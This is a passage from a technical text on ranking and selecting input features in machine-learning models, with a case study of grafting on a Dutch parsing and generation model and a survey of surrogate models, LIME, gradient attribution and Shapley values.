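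Logistic noise produces extreme values more often than normal noise, which makes the selection erratic. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* tested both by training networks from 20 different sets of starting weights to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels. The hard-concrete gates, which use logistic noise, picked quite different pixels from run to run, while the normal gates were much more consistent. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the hard-concrete gates and 92.4% with the normal gates, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in consistency.

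Gates give one ranking for a whole dataset only if all cases share them. For this reason, *GRAFT* (2026), a model of survival times unrelated to grafting, draws one set of stochastic gates for all the patients in a training batch. *InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses Gumbel-softmax draws to choose features separately for each case at each of several steps. This can help explain a single prediction, but to get an overall ranking, the analyst must also choose how to average over cases.

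### Adding features by trained attention weights

*Sequential Attention* adds features one at a time, as grafting does, so its entry order is the ranking. Let S be the set of features selected so far. Features in S enter the network unchanged, and the program multiplies each unselected feature i by

exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ), with the sum over all unselected features j.

The numbers wᵢ are *attention weights*, which training adjusts along with the network. The multipliers sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If three features remain with attention weights of 2, 1 and 0, their multipliers are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After training, the feature with the largest attention weight joins S, and the process repeats.

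In principle, selecting k features this way takes k training runs, while forward selection takes one run per candidate at every step. In practice, *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* divides a single run into k parts and adds one feature at the end of each. It was important to reset the attention weights after each addition, but not the network's other weights.

The same work proves that a simplified version for linear regression chooses the same features as orthogonal matching pursuit. This version replaces the multiplier with wᵢ itself, so an unselected feature has total weight βᵢ = wᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is its ordinary regression weight. It also puts an l2 penalty on both factors, which is equivalent to an l1 penalty on βᵢ by the inequality used for gates. Selected features have no penalty.

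While λ is large, every unselected feature has a weight of zero, and the selected features have their ordinary least-squares weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for an unselected feature has size |xᵢ·r|, where xᵢ is the feature's column of values and r is the remaining error. By the gradient test, no unselected feature can enter while λ exceeds the largest of these sizes. When λ falls just below that value, the feature with the largest gradient enters. Orthogonal matching pursuit would add the same feature, so the two methods can differ only in how they break ties.

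The proof doesn't extend to networks, and the experiments suggest that the equivalence doesn't hold there. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* adapted matching pursuit to networks by treating the hidden layers as fixed and scoring each feature by a gradient. When each method selected 50 of the 617 features in ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the gradient scores gave 72.7% accuracy, against 92.0% for Sequential Attention. On Mice Protein, which has 77 protein measurements, the two were about equal at 99.4% and 99.3%. In a second test with a different training budget, the gradient method fell to 55.6% on Mice Protein while Sequential Attention reached 98.4%. A gradient measured with the hidden layers fixed seems to be an unreliable guide to what a feature will contribute after those layers adjust to it. The same problem may affect grafting in networks, although grafting tests individual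 connections and refits fully after adding each one.

Attention weights only approximate the true gain from adding a feature. The researchers checked them on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training a separate model for every candidate pixel, with zero, nine or 49 pixels already selected. The ranking by attention weight agreed less well with the ranking from these models as the number of selected pixels grew, so the selection order is probably less reliable for features selected later.

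Adding several features at once also causes the problem seen with n-best grafting. In a test that selected 64 features within a fixed training budget, accuracy on ISOLET was 93.4% when the program added one feature at a time and 78.2% when it added all 64 together. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.2% on MNIST and stayed at 99.0% on Mice Protein. The chosen MNIST pixels clumped together, which suggests that many carried the same information.

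### Comparisons from 2026

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, compared four selection methods for networks on the same six datasets. Each method kept 50 features, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five random seeds. Deep-Lasso penalises the network's gradients with respect to its inputs, and FISTA-Net derives its layers from a solver for sparse problems. Their own method, AdLNet, is LassoNet trained partly on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most.

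| Dataset | LassoNet | FISTA-Net | Deep-Lasso | AdLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice Protein | 90.2 ± 2.2 | 94.2 ± 2.7 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 2.2 |
| MNIST | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 89.0 ± 11.3 | 86.0 ± 1.6 | 89.4 ± 0.9 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 77.3 ± 1.0 | 76.3 ± 5.7 | 78.9 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 1.7 |
| ISOLET | 82.0 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 2.9 | 82.7 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 1.0 |
| COIL-20 | 98.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 2.7 | 98.3 ± 0.8 | 99.2 ± 0.6 |
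| Activity | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.4 |

No method is best in every comparison, and many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the variation between seeds. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Lemhadri and colleagues had reported 95.8% accuracy for LassoNet on Mice Protein with 50 features. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a method orders the 50 features, because shuffling the list would leave every score unchanged.

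Adding irrelevant features to the data is a more direct test of a ranked list. In an earlier benchmark of this kind, *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), the results depended heavily on the task. LassoNet did very well when the label was the exclusive-or of two features, even among hundreds of irrelevant ones. But when the positive cases lay on a ring defined by two features, every model except random forests fell to near chance once there were more than 32 features in total.

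In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, comparing 14 selection methods and random choice on 71 real tabular datasets. They added columns of random noise, equal in number to 50%, 75% or 100% of the original features, and counted how many of the selected features were original. They also repeated each selection on 25 resampled versions of the data to see how much the chosen subset changed. Then they trained five kinds of model, including two neural networks, on the selected features.

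The F-test, a filter that scores each feature separately by how strongly it is related to the target, did best overall. It ranked at or near the top for rejecting noise and for stability, and was among the four best for prediction. Random-forest importance and a single decision tree led to somewhat better predictions but less stable selections. Both worked best when the final model was TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained on tables, rather than a tree-based model. Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence that matching the selector to the final model helps.

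None of the 14 methods was designed for networks, so the benchmark can't show whether LassoNet or gates would have beaten the F-test. It is also a fairly easy test of rejecting irrelevant features, because the noise was unrelated to everything else in the data, there were no planted copies of useful features, and an original feature counted as a correct choice even if it was useless. Still, someone who just wants a good small set of features for a network may not need a network to find it. Like any filter, the F-test can't be used to explain the network trained afterwards.

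### Starting weights and penalty schedules

On a convex problem, the path that training takes usually affects only the order in which grafting adds features, but in a network it can also change which features are selected. Huang and colleagues measured the consistency of LassoNet's selections with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. On Mice Protein, where LassoNet kept about 35% of the features, the index was 0.66, so two selections of equal size had about 80% of their features in common. On a version of MNIST with misleading colours, where it kept about 3%, the index across random starting weights was 0.456, or about 63% in common. AdLNet raised the two indices to 0.71 and 0.519.

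The strength of the penalty can matter even more. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* compared methods on Criteo, a dataset of over three billion advertising records with 39 features. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked advertisement higher than an unclicked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best five features under a lasso-type penalty gave an AUC of 0.683 when the penalty strength λ was 0.1, but only 0.502 when it was 0.0001. The choice of λ made little difference with 35 features, where the AUCs were 0.731 and 0.735.

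A penalty that is too strong early in training can permanently exclude a feature, even one that would become useful later. The gradient for a feature's gate is proportional to the feature's raw weights, and the gradient for those weights is proportional to the gate. If the gate and the weights both reach zero, both gradients vanish, and the feature cannot return without noise. Grafting on a convex problem avoids this because an unused feature's gradient stays informative.

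Non-convexity also has advantages. In simulated linear regressions with 64 features, ten of them relevant, stochastic gates needed fewer cases than the lasso to identify all ten, whether the features were independent or neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.3. But the analyst has no equivalent of the convex optimality conditions to check whether another run would have kept a feature that the network's list leaves out.

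## A case study: which features a Dutch parser and sentence generator relied on

In *Discriminative features in reversible stochastic attribute-value grammars* (2011), Daniël de Kok used grafting to study an existing statistical model of Dutch. The model was used both to choose the most likely reading of a sentence and to choose the most fluent sentence for a given meaning. De Kok wanted to know whether it relied on the same preferences in both tasks or had learned separate ones for each. In the slides for his talk, he wrote that we can and should understand statistical models, and he used the order in which grafting added features to understand this one.

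### One model for two tasks

The model is part of Alpino, a computer grammar of Dutch with about 500 detailed rules. A grammar that covers ordinary text also permits readings that no person would notice. In *Wide Coverage Parsing with Stochastic Attribute Value Grammars*, van Noord and Malouf give the English example "The tourist saw museums". A program may take "saw" as a noun, as in "the circular saw blades", and read the whole string as a noun phrase. Alpino found an average of 649 readings per sentence in de Kok's training text. Alpino can also generate many sentences from one meaning, some of them clumsy.

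Researchers usually trained one model to choose among readings and another to choose among sentences. De Kok, Plank and van Noord (2011), in *Reversible Stochastic Attribute-Value Grammars*, replaced the two with a single *reversible* model. It is a maximum-entropy model, which extends the logistic classifier to a choice among any number of candidates. For an input c, which is either a sentence or a meaning, the probability of candidate d is

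p(d|c) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(c, d)) / Z(c),

where fᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, and Z(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the candidates for c sum to 1. Each feature has the same weight in both tasks.

De Kok illustrates the idea with *Jan zag de man*, which normally means "Jan saw the man". Dutch also allows the object to come first, so the sentence could mean "the man saw Jan". Suppose one feature marks an object at the start of a sentence and has a weight of −1.2. If the two readings are otherwise equal, the one with Jan as the subject has a probability of 0.77. In generation, the same weight makes *Jan zag de man* more probable than *de man zag Jan* for expressing that Jan saw the man. A parser without this preference would often misread the generator's output.

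Some features can affect only parsing or only generation. If a feature has the same value for every candidate, it multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. All the readings of a sentence contain the same words, so the probability of the word sequence cannot help to choose among them. Likewise, all the sentences for one meaning have the same grammatical links between words, so those links cannot help to choose among the sentences. De Kok sorted the features into five classes.

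| Class | What the features record | Task they can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Grammatical links, such as "beer" as the object of "drink" | Parsing |
| Lexical | How a word is read, such as "play" as an intransitive verb | Parsing |
| N-gram | How probable the sequence of words, or of parts of speech, is in newspaper text | Generation |
| Rule | Which grammar rules the candidate uses | Both |
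| Syntactic | Broader patterns, such as an object at the start of the sentence | Both |

De Kok and colleagues trained the model on 7,154 newspaper sentences and tested it on 2,267 sentences from the newspaper *Trouw*. For parsing, they measured *concept accuracy*, which is the number of grammatical links shared by the chosen and correct readings, divided by the number of links in whichever reading has more.

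The General Text Matcher (GTM) scored the generator's output by comparing each chosen sentence with the original and rewarding long runs of matching words. The size of a match is the square root of the sum of the squared run lengths. Suppose the original is *zij heeft met de hond gelopen* ("she has walked with the dog") and the model chooses the less fluent *zij heeft gelopen met de hond*. The sentences share runs of two, three and one words, so the match has size √(4 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.7, compared with 6 for a perfect copy.

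| Choice of candidate | Parsing: concept accuracy (%) | Generation: GTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 75.88 | 55.72 |
| By a separate model for the task | 90.93 | 71.82 |
| By the reversible model | 90.87 | 71.69 |
| Best available | 94.86 | 86.63 |

The reversible model's scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of the separate models, but this doesn't establish that parsing and generation share preferences. The reversible model had 25,578 features, and it could have been two models stored in one list of weights, parsing mainly with dependency and lexical features and generating mainly with n-gram features.

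### Choosing a method for the ranking

To find out, de Kok needed to rank the features by how much they helped. De Kok had already explained in *Feature Selection for Fluency Ranking* that the size of a weight is a poor guide, because training may split the weight among overlapping features.

An l1 penalty does not rank the features, although it compressed both models well. With λ = 0.0002, it reduced the parsing model from 25,237 features to 2,346, and concept accuracy fell only from 90.94% to 90.90%. The generation model shrank from 1,734 features to 607 with no loss in GTM score.

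De Kok therefore compared three methods that add features in order: grafting, grafting-light (which takes one descent step instead of refitting the model) and gain-based selection. Each method selected 1,711 features, ten per step. He then trained new models on the first n features of each list, for increasing n, and scored them on the test sentences. Grafting did best in both tasks. Grafting-light was close behind and, according to de Kok's poster, *Discriminative Features in Stochastic Attribute-Value Grammars*, several times faster. Gain-based selection was far less effective. In generation, the score rose slowly after about the first 50 features.

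To save time, however, the gain-based method assumed that a feature's gain never rises when other features are added, so it recalculated the gain of only the candidate at the top of its list. A feature that becomes useful later may then stay near the bottom. For the feature in an earlier example whose gradient rose from 0.05 to 0.40, the gain under squared loss would rise from about 0.001 to 0.08, but the program would keep using the old figure. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this shortcut than against choosing features by gain in general.

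The comparison also favors the list that makes accuracy rise fastest. This standard makes sense for someone who wants a compact model, but a list could score well on it and still differ from the features the full model uses.

### How much each class contributed

De Kok next used grafting to select 300 features for each of three models: the parsing model, the generation model and the reversible model. For each list, he trained a model on the first feature, another on the first two, and so on up to 300. He defined the contribution of feature i as

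c(fᵢ) = [e(p₀..ᵢ) − e(p₀..ᵢ₋₁)] / [e(p₀..ₙ) − e(p₀)],

where e is the score (concept accuracy or GTM), p₀..ᵢ is the model trained on the first i features, p₀ is a model that treats all candidates as equally probable, and n is 300. Suppose the score rises from 76% to 90% over the whole list, and the fifth feature raises it from 82.0% to 83.4%. That feature then contributes 1.4/14, or 10%.

The table gives the total contribution of each class, as a percentage.

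| Class | Parsing, separate model | Parsing, reversible model | Generation, separate model | Generation, reversible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 21.53 | 13.35 | 0.00 | −4.21 |
| Lexical | 33.68 | 32.62 | 0.00 | −1.49 |
| N-gram | 0.00 | 0.00 | 81.39 | 83.41 |
| Rule | 37.61 | 47.35 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| Syntactic | 7.04 | 6.26 | 3.66 | 4.59 |

Each column should sum to 100 by the formula, but the sums range from 98.75 to 99.86. De Kok doesn't explain the shortfall, which is too small to affect the main results.

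In parsing, the task-specific features (dependency and lexical) contributed about 55% of the gain in the separate model and 46% in the reversible one. The reversible model therefore relied on them less, although de Kok had worried that it might rely on them more. Since the whole gain is about 15 points of concept accuracy, the difference is roughly 1.4 points. The table's figures for the reversible model add up to 45.97%, while de Kok's text gives 45.79%, probably because two digits were swapped.

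In generation, the two n-gram features, which can't affect parsing, contributed about 80% of the gain in both models. So the shared features contributed over half of the gain in parsing but only about a fifth in generation. De Kok's conclusion that the model relies on shared features is therefore better supported for parsing. For generation, he argues only that the reversible model relies on task-specific features no more than the separate model does.

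Some small classes of features contributed more than larger ones, so counting the features in each class would have been misleading. Of the 300 features selected for the reversible model, 190 were shared between parsing and generation, 108 were specific to parsing and two were specific to generation. The two generation-specific features contributed far more to generation than the 190 shared ones did. In parsing, 24 lexical features contributed about five times as much as 36 syntactic ones.

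### Negative contributions

Dependency and lexical features have negative contributions in generation, even though they can't affect the choice between sentences. De Kok attributes this to refitting the model. When a dependency feature enters the reversible model, training adjusts the weights of the shared features to suit it. The new weights may improve parsing but make sentence ranking slightly worse, and the formula counts that loss as the dependency feature's contribution.

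If we instead set the weights of all the dependency features to zero in a finished model, it would still choose the same sentences, so by that test these features contribute nothing to generation. The figure of −4.21 therefore measures how including the features in training affects the rest of the model, rather than how much the model uses them.

To compare the two generation models, de Kok dropped the feature classes with negative contributions and rescaled the positive ones. The positive contributions in the reversible model sum to 104.45, and dividing by this total gives shares of about 80% for n-gram features (down from 83.41%), 15.75% for rule features and 4.39% for syntactic features. Compared with the separate model, this looks like a small shift towards shared features, which de Kok also describes as mild.

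The shift depends on how the correction spreads the losses. Both n-gram features entered the reversible model before any feature specific to parsing, so they had made their 83.41% contribution before the losses occurred. Only rule and syntactic features could make up for the losses, and their contributions include this recovery. If we subtract the whole loss of 5.70 from these two classes, their combined share is 15.3%, compared with 17.8% in the separate model, and the shift reverses. In both cases, the difference amounts to less than half a GTM point, so it is safest to conclude that the two models depend on n-gram features about equally.

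### Reading the top twenty as claims about Dutch

To study individual features, de Kok selected the first 20 for the reversible model again, adding one per step instead of ten to avoid overlap within batches. The word-sequence and part-of-speech features had taken the first two places with ten per step, but a lexical feature now came between them, presumably because the part-of-speech feature had a smaller gradient once the word-sequence feature was in the model.

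The table describes ten of the twenty. A plus sign means that the feature makes a candidate more probable.

| Place | Sign | What the feature records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | Probability of the word sequence |
| 2 | + | Probability of the readings given to the words, estimated from a large parsed corpus |
| 3 | + | Probability of the sequence of parts of speech |
| 4 | − | A noun phrase that is just a bare noun |
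| 6 | − | Phrases joined by a conjunction that differ in depth |
| 9 | − | A word read as an adjective |
| 11 | − | A noun phrase other than the subject at the start of the sentence |
| 12 | + | An adjective combined with a noun |
| 17 | + | Phrases joined by a conjunction and built by the same rule |
| 19 | + | A prepositional phrase that modifies a verb |

Eleven of the twenty features are rule or syntactic ones, which both tasks share. The first three can each affect only one task.

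The 11th-ranked feature is the preference for putting the subject first. It makes *Spanje won de wereldbeker* ("Spain won the World Cup") more probable than *de wereldbeker won Spanje*, which has the same meaning but starts with the object. The eighth-ranked feature, which penalises a noun phrase to the left of the verb, often has the same effect, so this preference entered the model earlier than its rank of 11th suggests.

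The same subject-first feature came fourth in de Kok's earlier study of generation, which used gain-based selection and sentences from the Dutch Wikipedia. Two methods therefore found it in two kinds of text, which is good evidence of a real pattern in written Dutch. The Wikipedia evidence is somewhat weaker. The 2011 study used annotated sentences, but the earlier one took Alpino's preferred reading of each sentence as correct, and Alpino already favoured readings with the subject first.

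Other entries depend more on the corpus. The last three of the top ten features from Wikipedia concern punctuation, which de Kok links to the many definitions and clarifications in Wikipedia's articles. Two features in the newspaper list also concern punctuation, but they favour leaving out optional punctuation.

The model compares readings of the same sentence, so some entries don't make sense as statements about Dutch alone. The negative weight for adjectives means that, other things being equal, a reading with more words labelled as adjectives is more likely to be wrong, not that Dutch speakers avoid adjectives. An adjective in front of a noun also activates the positive feature in 12th place, which offsets the penalty, so the two features together mostly penalise adjectives in other positions. The penalty on bare nouns may similarly reflect a common parsing error, since a program that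 misreads a word as a noun often produces a bare noun phrase.

De Kok groups the 19th-ranked feature with others that favour putting a modifier to the left of its verb. But by van Noord and Malouf's definition, features of this type record only the kind of link and the parts of speech of the two words, not their order, so this feature can't favour left placement by itself. It may counterbalance higher-ranked features that favour attaching prepositional phrases to nouns.

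The scale of the features may also affect the list. In the earlier study, the word-sequence feature came first with a weight of only 0.012, while the feature in eighth place had a weight of 0.251. Such a small weight on a useful feature suggests that its values are large, and large values produce large gradients. De Kok doesn't report standardising the features, so some of the rule features might have entered earlier if all the features had been on a common scale.

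### How credit depends on order

When features overlap, their contributions depend on which enters first. We can see this in the earlier example with three features, where y = x₁ + 0.6x₃ plus noise, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. If we leave out x₃ and the penalty, we can measure how far each added feature lowers the average squared error.

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
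| x₁, then x₂ | 1.00 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Both orders produce the same final model, with a weight of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but in the second order x₂ still receives 81% of the credit. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping gives the general formulas for two features and warns that taking the order from an automatic selection procedure can make the shares quite arbitrary.

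Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives x₁ a credit of 0.595 and x₂ a credit of 0.405. This removes the dependence on order but still gives credit to x₂, which has no weight. Grömping argues that whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If x₂ influences y by changing x₁, someone who wants to know where to intervene would want x₂ to receive some credit, but if x₂ is only a by-product of x₁, it should receive none.

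De Kok's earlier study contains the scores needed to repeat this test on real data. Each score is the share of test cases in which a model chose the sentence closest to the original.

| Features in the model | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 7.78 |
| Part-of-speech sequence | 20.39 |
| Word sequence | 27.99 |
| Both | 29.08 |
| All 490,667 features | 42.20 |

The full model scores 34.42 points above random choice. The part-of-speech feature contributes 12.61 of those points (37%) if it enters first, but 1.09 (3%) if it enters after the word-sequence feature. The word-sequence feature contributes 59% if it enters first and 25% if it enters after the part-of-speech feature. Together they contribute 62% in either order, so a class total is more reliable than the figures for its members, at least when the whole class enters before the other features.

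Each class's share of the gain also depends on the order in which the classes enter. Probable word sequences tend to follow the usual word order, so the n-gram features partly overlap with features such as the one for putting the subject first. Because the n-gram features enter first, they get all the credit for this overlap. If the rule and syntactic features had entered first, their share of the gain in generation would probably have been more than a fifth. So the low figure is only weak evidence that the shared preferences matter little in generation.

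Order may also explain part of the shift in parsing from 55% to 46%. In a maximum-entropy model, a feature's gradient is the difference between its average value under the model and its average value among the correct candidates, averaged over all inputs. For a feature specific to parsing, this difference is zero when the input is a meaning. De Kok and colleagues trained the reversible model on 7,133 sentences and 3,688 meanings. If every input counts equally, adding the meanings reduces such a feature's gradient to about 66% of its value in the separate parsing model.

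Suppose a dependency feature has a gradient of 0.30 in the parsing model and 0.20 in the reversible model, while an overlapping rule feature has a gradient of 0.25 in both. The dependency feature enters the parsing model first, but the rule feature enters the reversible model first and is credited with the contribution they share. The rule class would then gain credit and the dependency class would lose it, as in de Kok's table, even if the finished models used the two features in the same way when parsing. Scoring both models with the features in the same order would show how much of the shift remains.

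Another check is to vary the order deliberately. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, add features in many random orders and compare what each one contributes before and after each of the others. With 300 features, each order requires 300 trained models, so 100 random orders would require 30,000. De Kok could have tested the order of his five classes with far fewer models, since there are only 120 possible orders and each requires five models.

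*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem in boosted trees, where the first feature chosen from a correlated group gains a slight advantage that grows over later trees. In boosting, the order of selection changes the trained model itself, whereas in grafting with a convex loss it generally changes only how much credit each feature gets.

### From the refitted models to the original

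De Kok calculates each feature's contribution by comparing two newly trained models, neither of which is the original reversible model with its 25,578 features. His method mainly tests whether a feature is needed, as does leaving out a feature and retraining, which *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as not holding the fitted model fixed. His results show that a new model can perform competitively using a few hundred features, most of them shared between parsing and generation.

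Similarly, according to the University of Groningen's *PhD ceremony Mr. D.J.A. de Kok* (2013), his later dissertation shows that a small number of linguistically informed properties are enough to determine whether a sentence is comprehensible and fluent. "Linguistically informed" fits fluency less well, because the most effective feature there is the probability of a sequence of words, calculated without any grammar.

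The original model may distribute its weights very differently from the ranked list. De Kok and colleagues trained it with an l2 penalty, which is smaller when weight is spread over overlapping features than when it is concentrated on one. In the earlier study, de Kok found that a frequency-based method had selected 13 features in a row that all represented the same grammar rule. Grafting might select only one of them, while the original model might use all 13. A feature's absence from the top 300 is therefore not evidence that the original model ignores it.

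Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar decisions. Two parsers that each get about 91% of the grammatical links right could disagree on up to about 18% of them. De Kok reports average scores but not how often the small models chose the same reading or sentence as the original.

The best evidence that parsing and generation share preferences comes from training one model on data for both tasks. De Kok and colleagues trained a generation model on only 234 hand-annotated meanings, then trained a reversible model on the same meanings plus the parsing data. The GTM score rose from 70.54 to 71.20, a statistically significant improvement. Parsing data can improve generation only by changing the weights of features that affect both tasks, so the reversible model must have learned something from parsing that helped with generation. Unlike a ranking, this result doesn't depend on the order in which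 features were selected, but it also doesn't identify which features were responsible.

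## Ranking the inputs of a model that is already trained

Grafting always trains a new model, so de Kok's lists could not establish which inputs the original reversible model used. To rank the inputs of an existing model, an analyst can keep the selection method but use the model's outputs as the target instead of the recorded labels. The analyst can also alter the inputs and measure how the outputs change, without using a selection method.

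### Training a simple model on another model's outputs

A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to the outputs of another model to explain it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as examples. To build a surrogate by grafting, the analyst runs the original model on a set of cases, records its outputs, and uses grafting to fit a new model to those outputs. The order in which features enter the surrogate ranks them by how much they help to reproduce the original model's behaviour.

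Suppose a trained model computes f = x₁ + 0.6x₃ on the features from the earlier three-feature example, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The features have the same covariances with f as they had with y, so grafting with λ = 0.1 again admits x₁ and x₃ but not x₂. Because the outputs contain no noise, the analyst can lower λ almost to zero and recover the weights 1 and 0.6 nearly exactly. The analyst can also run the model on new cases, including unusual ones where x₁ is high and x₂ is low.

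The result is worse if the analyst's records lack x₁. The best linear surrogate is then 0.9x₂ + 0.6x₃, which relies mainly on a feature that f ignores. A common measure of agreement between a surrogate g and the original f is

R² = 1 − E(f − g)²/Var(f),

the share of the variation in f that g reproduces. Here it is 1 − 0.19/1.36, or 0.86. If the features are normally distributed and both models predict infection when their output is positive, they make the same decision for about 88% of patients.

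*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists AUC and rank correlation as other measures of agreement. All of them compare outputs, so none can show whether two models use the same inputs, even when the outputs match perfectly. The two infection models from the hospital example give the same output for every ordinary patient, so each is a perfect surrogate for the other, but only model B uses the Celsius column.

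A surrogate may also miss the part of a model that matters most for accuracy. In the regression tasks of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates often matched a neural network's outputs closely but predicted the real target less accurately than the network. In some cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's output that the surrogates missed evidently contained much of what the network had learned beyond a linear model.

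Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured both kinds of agreement for eleven language models. They wanted to know whether an open model can stand in for one that outsiders cannot inspect, so none of the models had learned to imitate another. For each of 3,270 yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset, they recorded the log-odds of each model's answer, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between the answers but only 0.451 between the effects of the deletions.

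The gap between these figures exaggerates the problem. Models that usually answer correctly will have high log-odds for one group of questions and low log-odds for the other, which alone makes their outputs correlate. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between answers was 0.66 overall but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. On questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap reversed. But 0.451 is still low, so an analyst who ranked the sentences by their effect on one model would have only a rough guide to their effect on another.

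### Explaining one prediction with LIME

A linear surrogate fitted to all cases can miss a feature. If f = x₁² and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance between x₁ and f is zero, so grafting never adds the only feature the model uses. A line fitted only to nearby cases does detect x₁, with a slope of about 2 near x₁ = 1 and about −2 near x₁ = −1.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore fitted a separate surrogate around each prediction they wanted to explain. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs only the model's outputs. For a text classifier, it works as follows.

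1. Treat each word in the document as a feature that equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted.
2. Create thousands of variants of the document by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on each variant z and record f(z), the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Compute the closeness of each variant to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.
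5. Compute the lasso path for these data and keep the first K words to enter.
6. Fit a linear model g to those K words by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The last step has no penalty, so it removes the lasso's shrinkage. The resulting K weights are the explanation. For images, the features are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting.

LIME deletes words without regard to how often they occur together in real documents. A word the classifier ignores should therefore get a weight near zero, even if it usually appears next to a word the classifier uses. If the surrogate were fitted to ordinary documents instead, the effects of the two words would be hard to separate.

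The ranking can depend on the scale of the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear surrogate can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds may therefore be a more natural target, although changes in them are less directly related to the model's decision. Suppose a document has log-odds of 3, and deleting one word lowers them by 2 while deleting another raises them by 2.5. The second word ranks higher on the log-odds scale, but the first ranks higher on the probability scale, because deleting it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, while deleting the second raises it only to 0.996.

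To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME, with K = 10, recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that the method finds the inputs a simple model uses, but weaker evidence about large networks, which may use every word. The score also did not measure how well LIME ranked the words.

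They also showed that such lists can reveal a bad model. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but its explanations contained words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. Retraining it without many such words lowered its accuracy on the held-out posts to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on the web pages to 69.0%.

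In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted it and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The header words and the snow were informative in the training data, so ranking the inputs from that data alone would not have shown that using them was a problem.

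### Scoring a fixed model without a surrogate

*Gradient attribution* uses the rate at which the model's output changes with an input,

∂f/∂xⱼ.

This differs from the gradient in grafting, which is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight. A program can compute it for all the inputs in one backward pass through a network, but it covers only very small changes. If f = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x⁰ to the actual input:

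(xⱼ − xⱼ⁰) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line.

With a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The result depends on the reference, which for images is often a black picture.

*Permutation importance* covers a whole dataset. It measures how much the loss rises when the analyst shuffles one column:

average loss with xⱼ shuffled − average loss with the original data.

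Fisher and colleagues' model reliance is the ratio of the same two losses. Shuffling requires no retraining, but it does require the true labels.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the analyst defines a value v(S) for every set S of features and computes

φⱼ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders in which they could enter, and S is the set that precedes feature j in each order. A widely used method called SHAP takes v(S) to be the average output of the model when only the features in S are known, and so divides a single prediction among its inputs.

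Two definitions of this average are common. The *interventional* version fixes the features in S at their values for the case and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated to S. The *conditional* version averages over cases that have those values, so the features in S provide information about the others. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

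The table shows these methods applied to f = x₁ + 0.6x₃, assuming normally distributed features. The Shapley values are for a patient with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, and the labels are f plus noise. The last row gives the order-averaged credit from refitted models, with x₃ now included, so it does not describe f itself.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Permutation importance (rise in average squared error) | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
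| Shapley value, interventional | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
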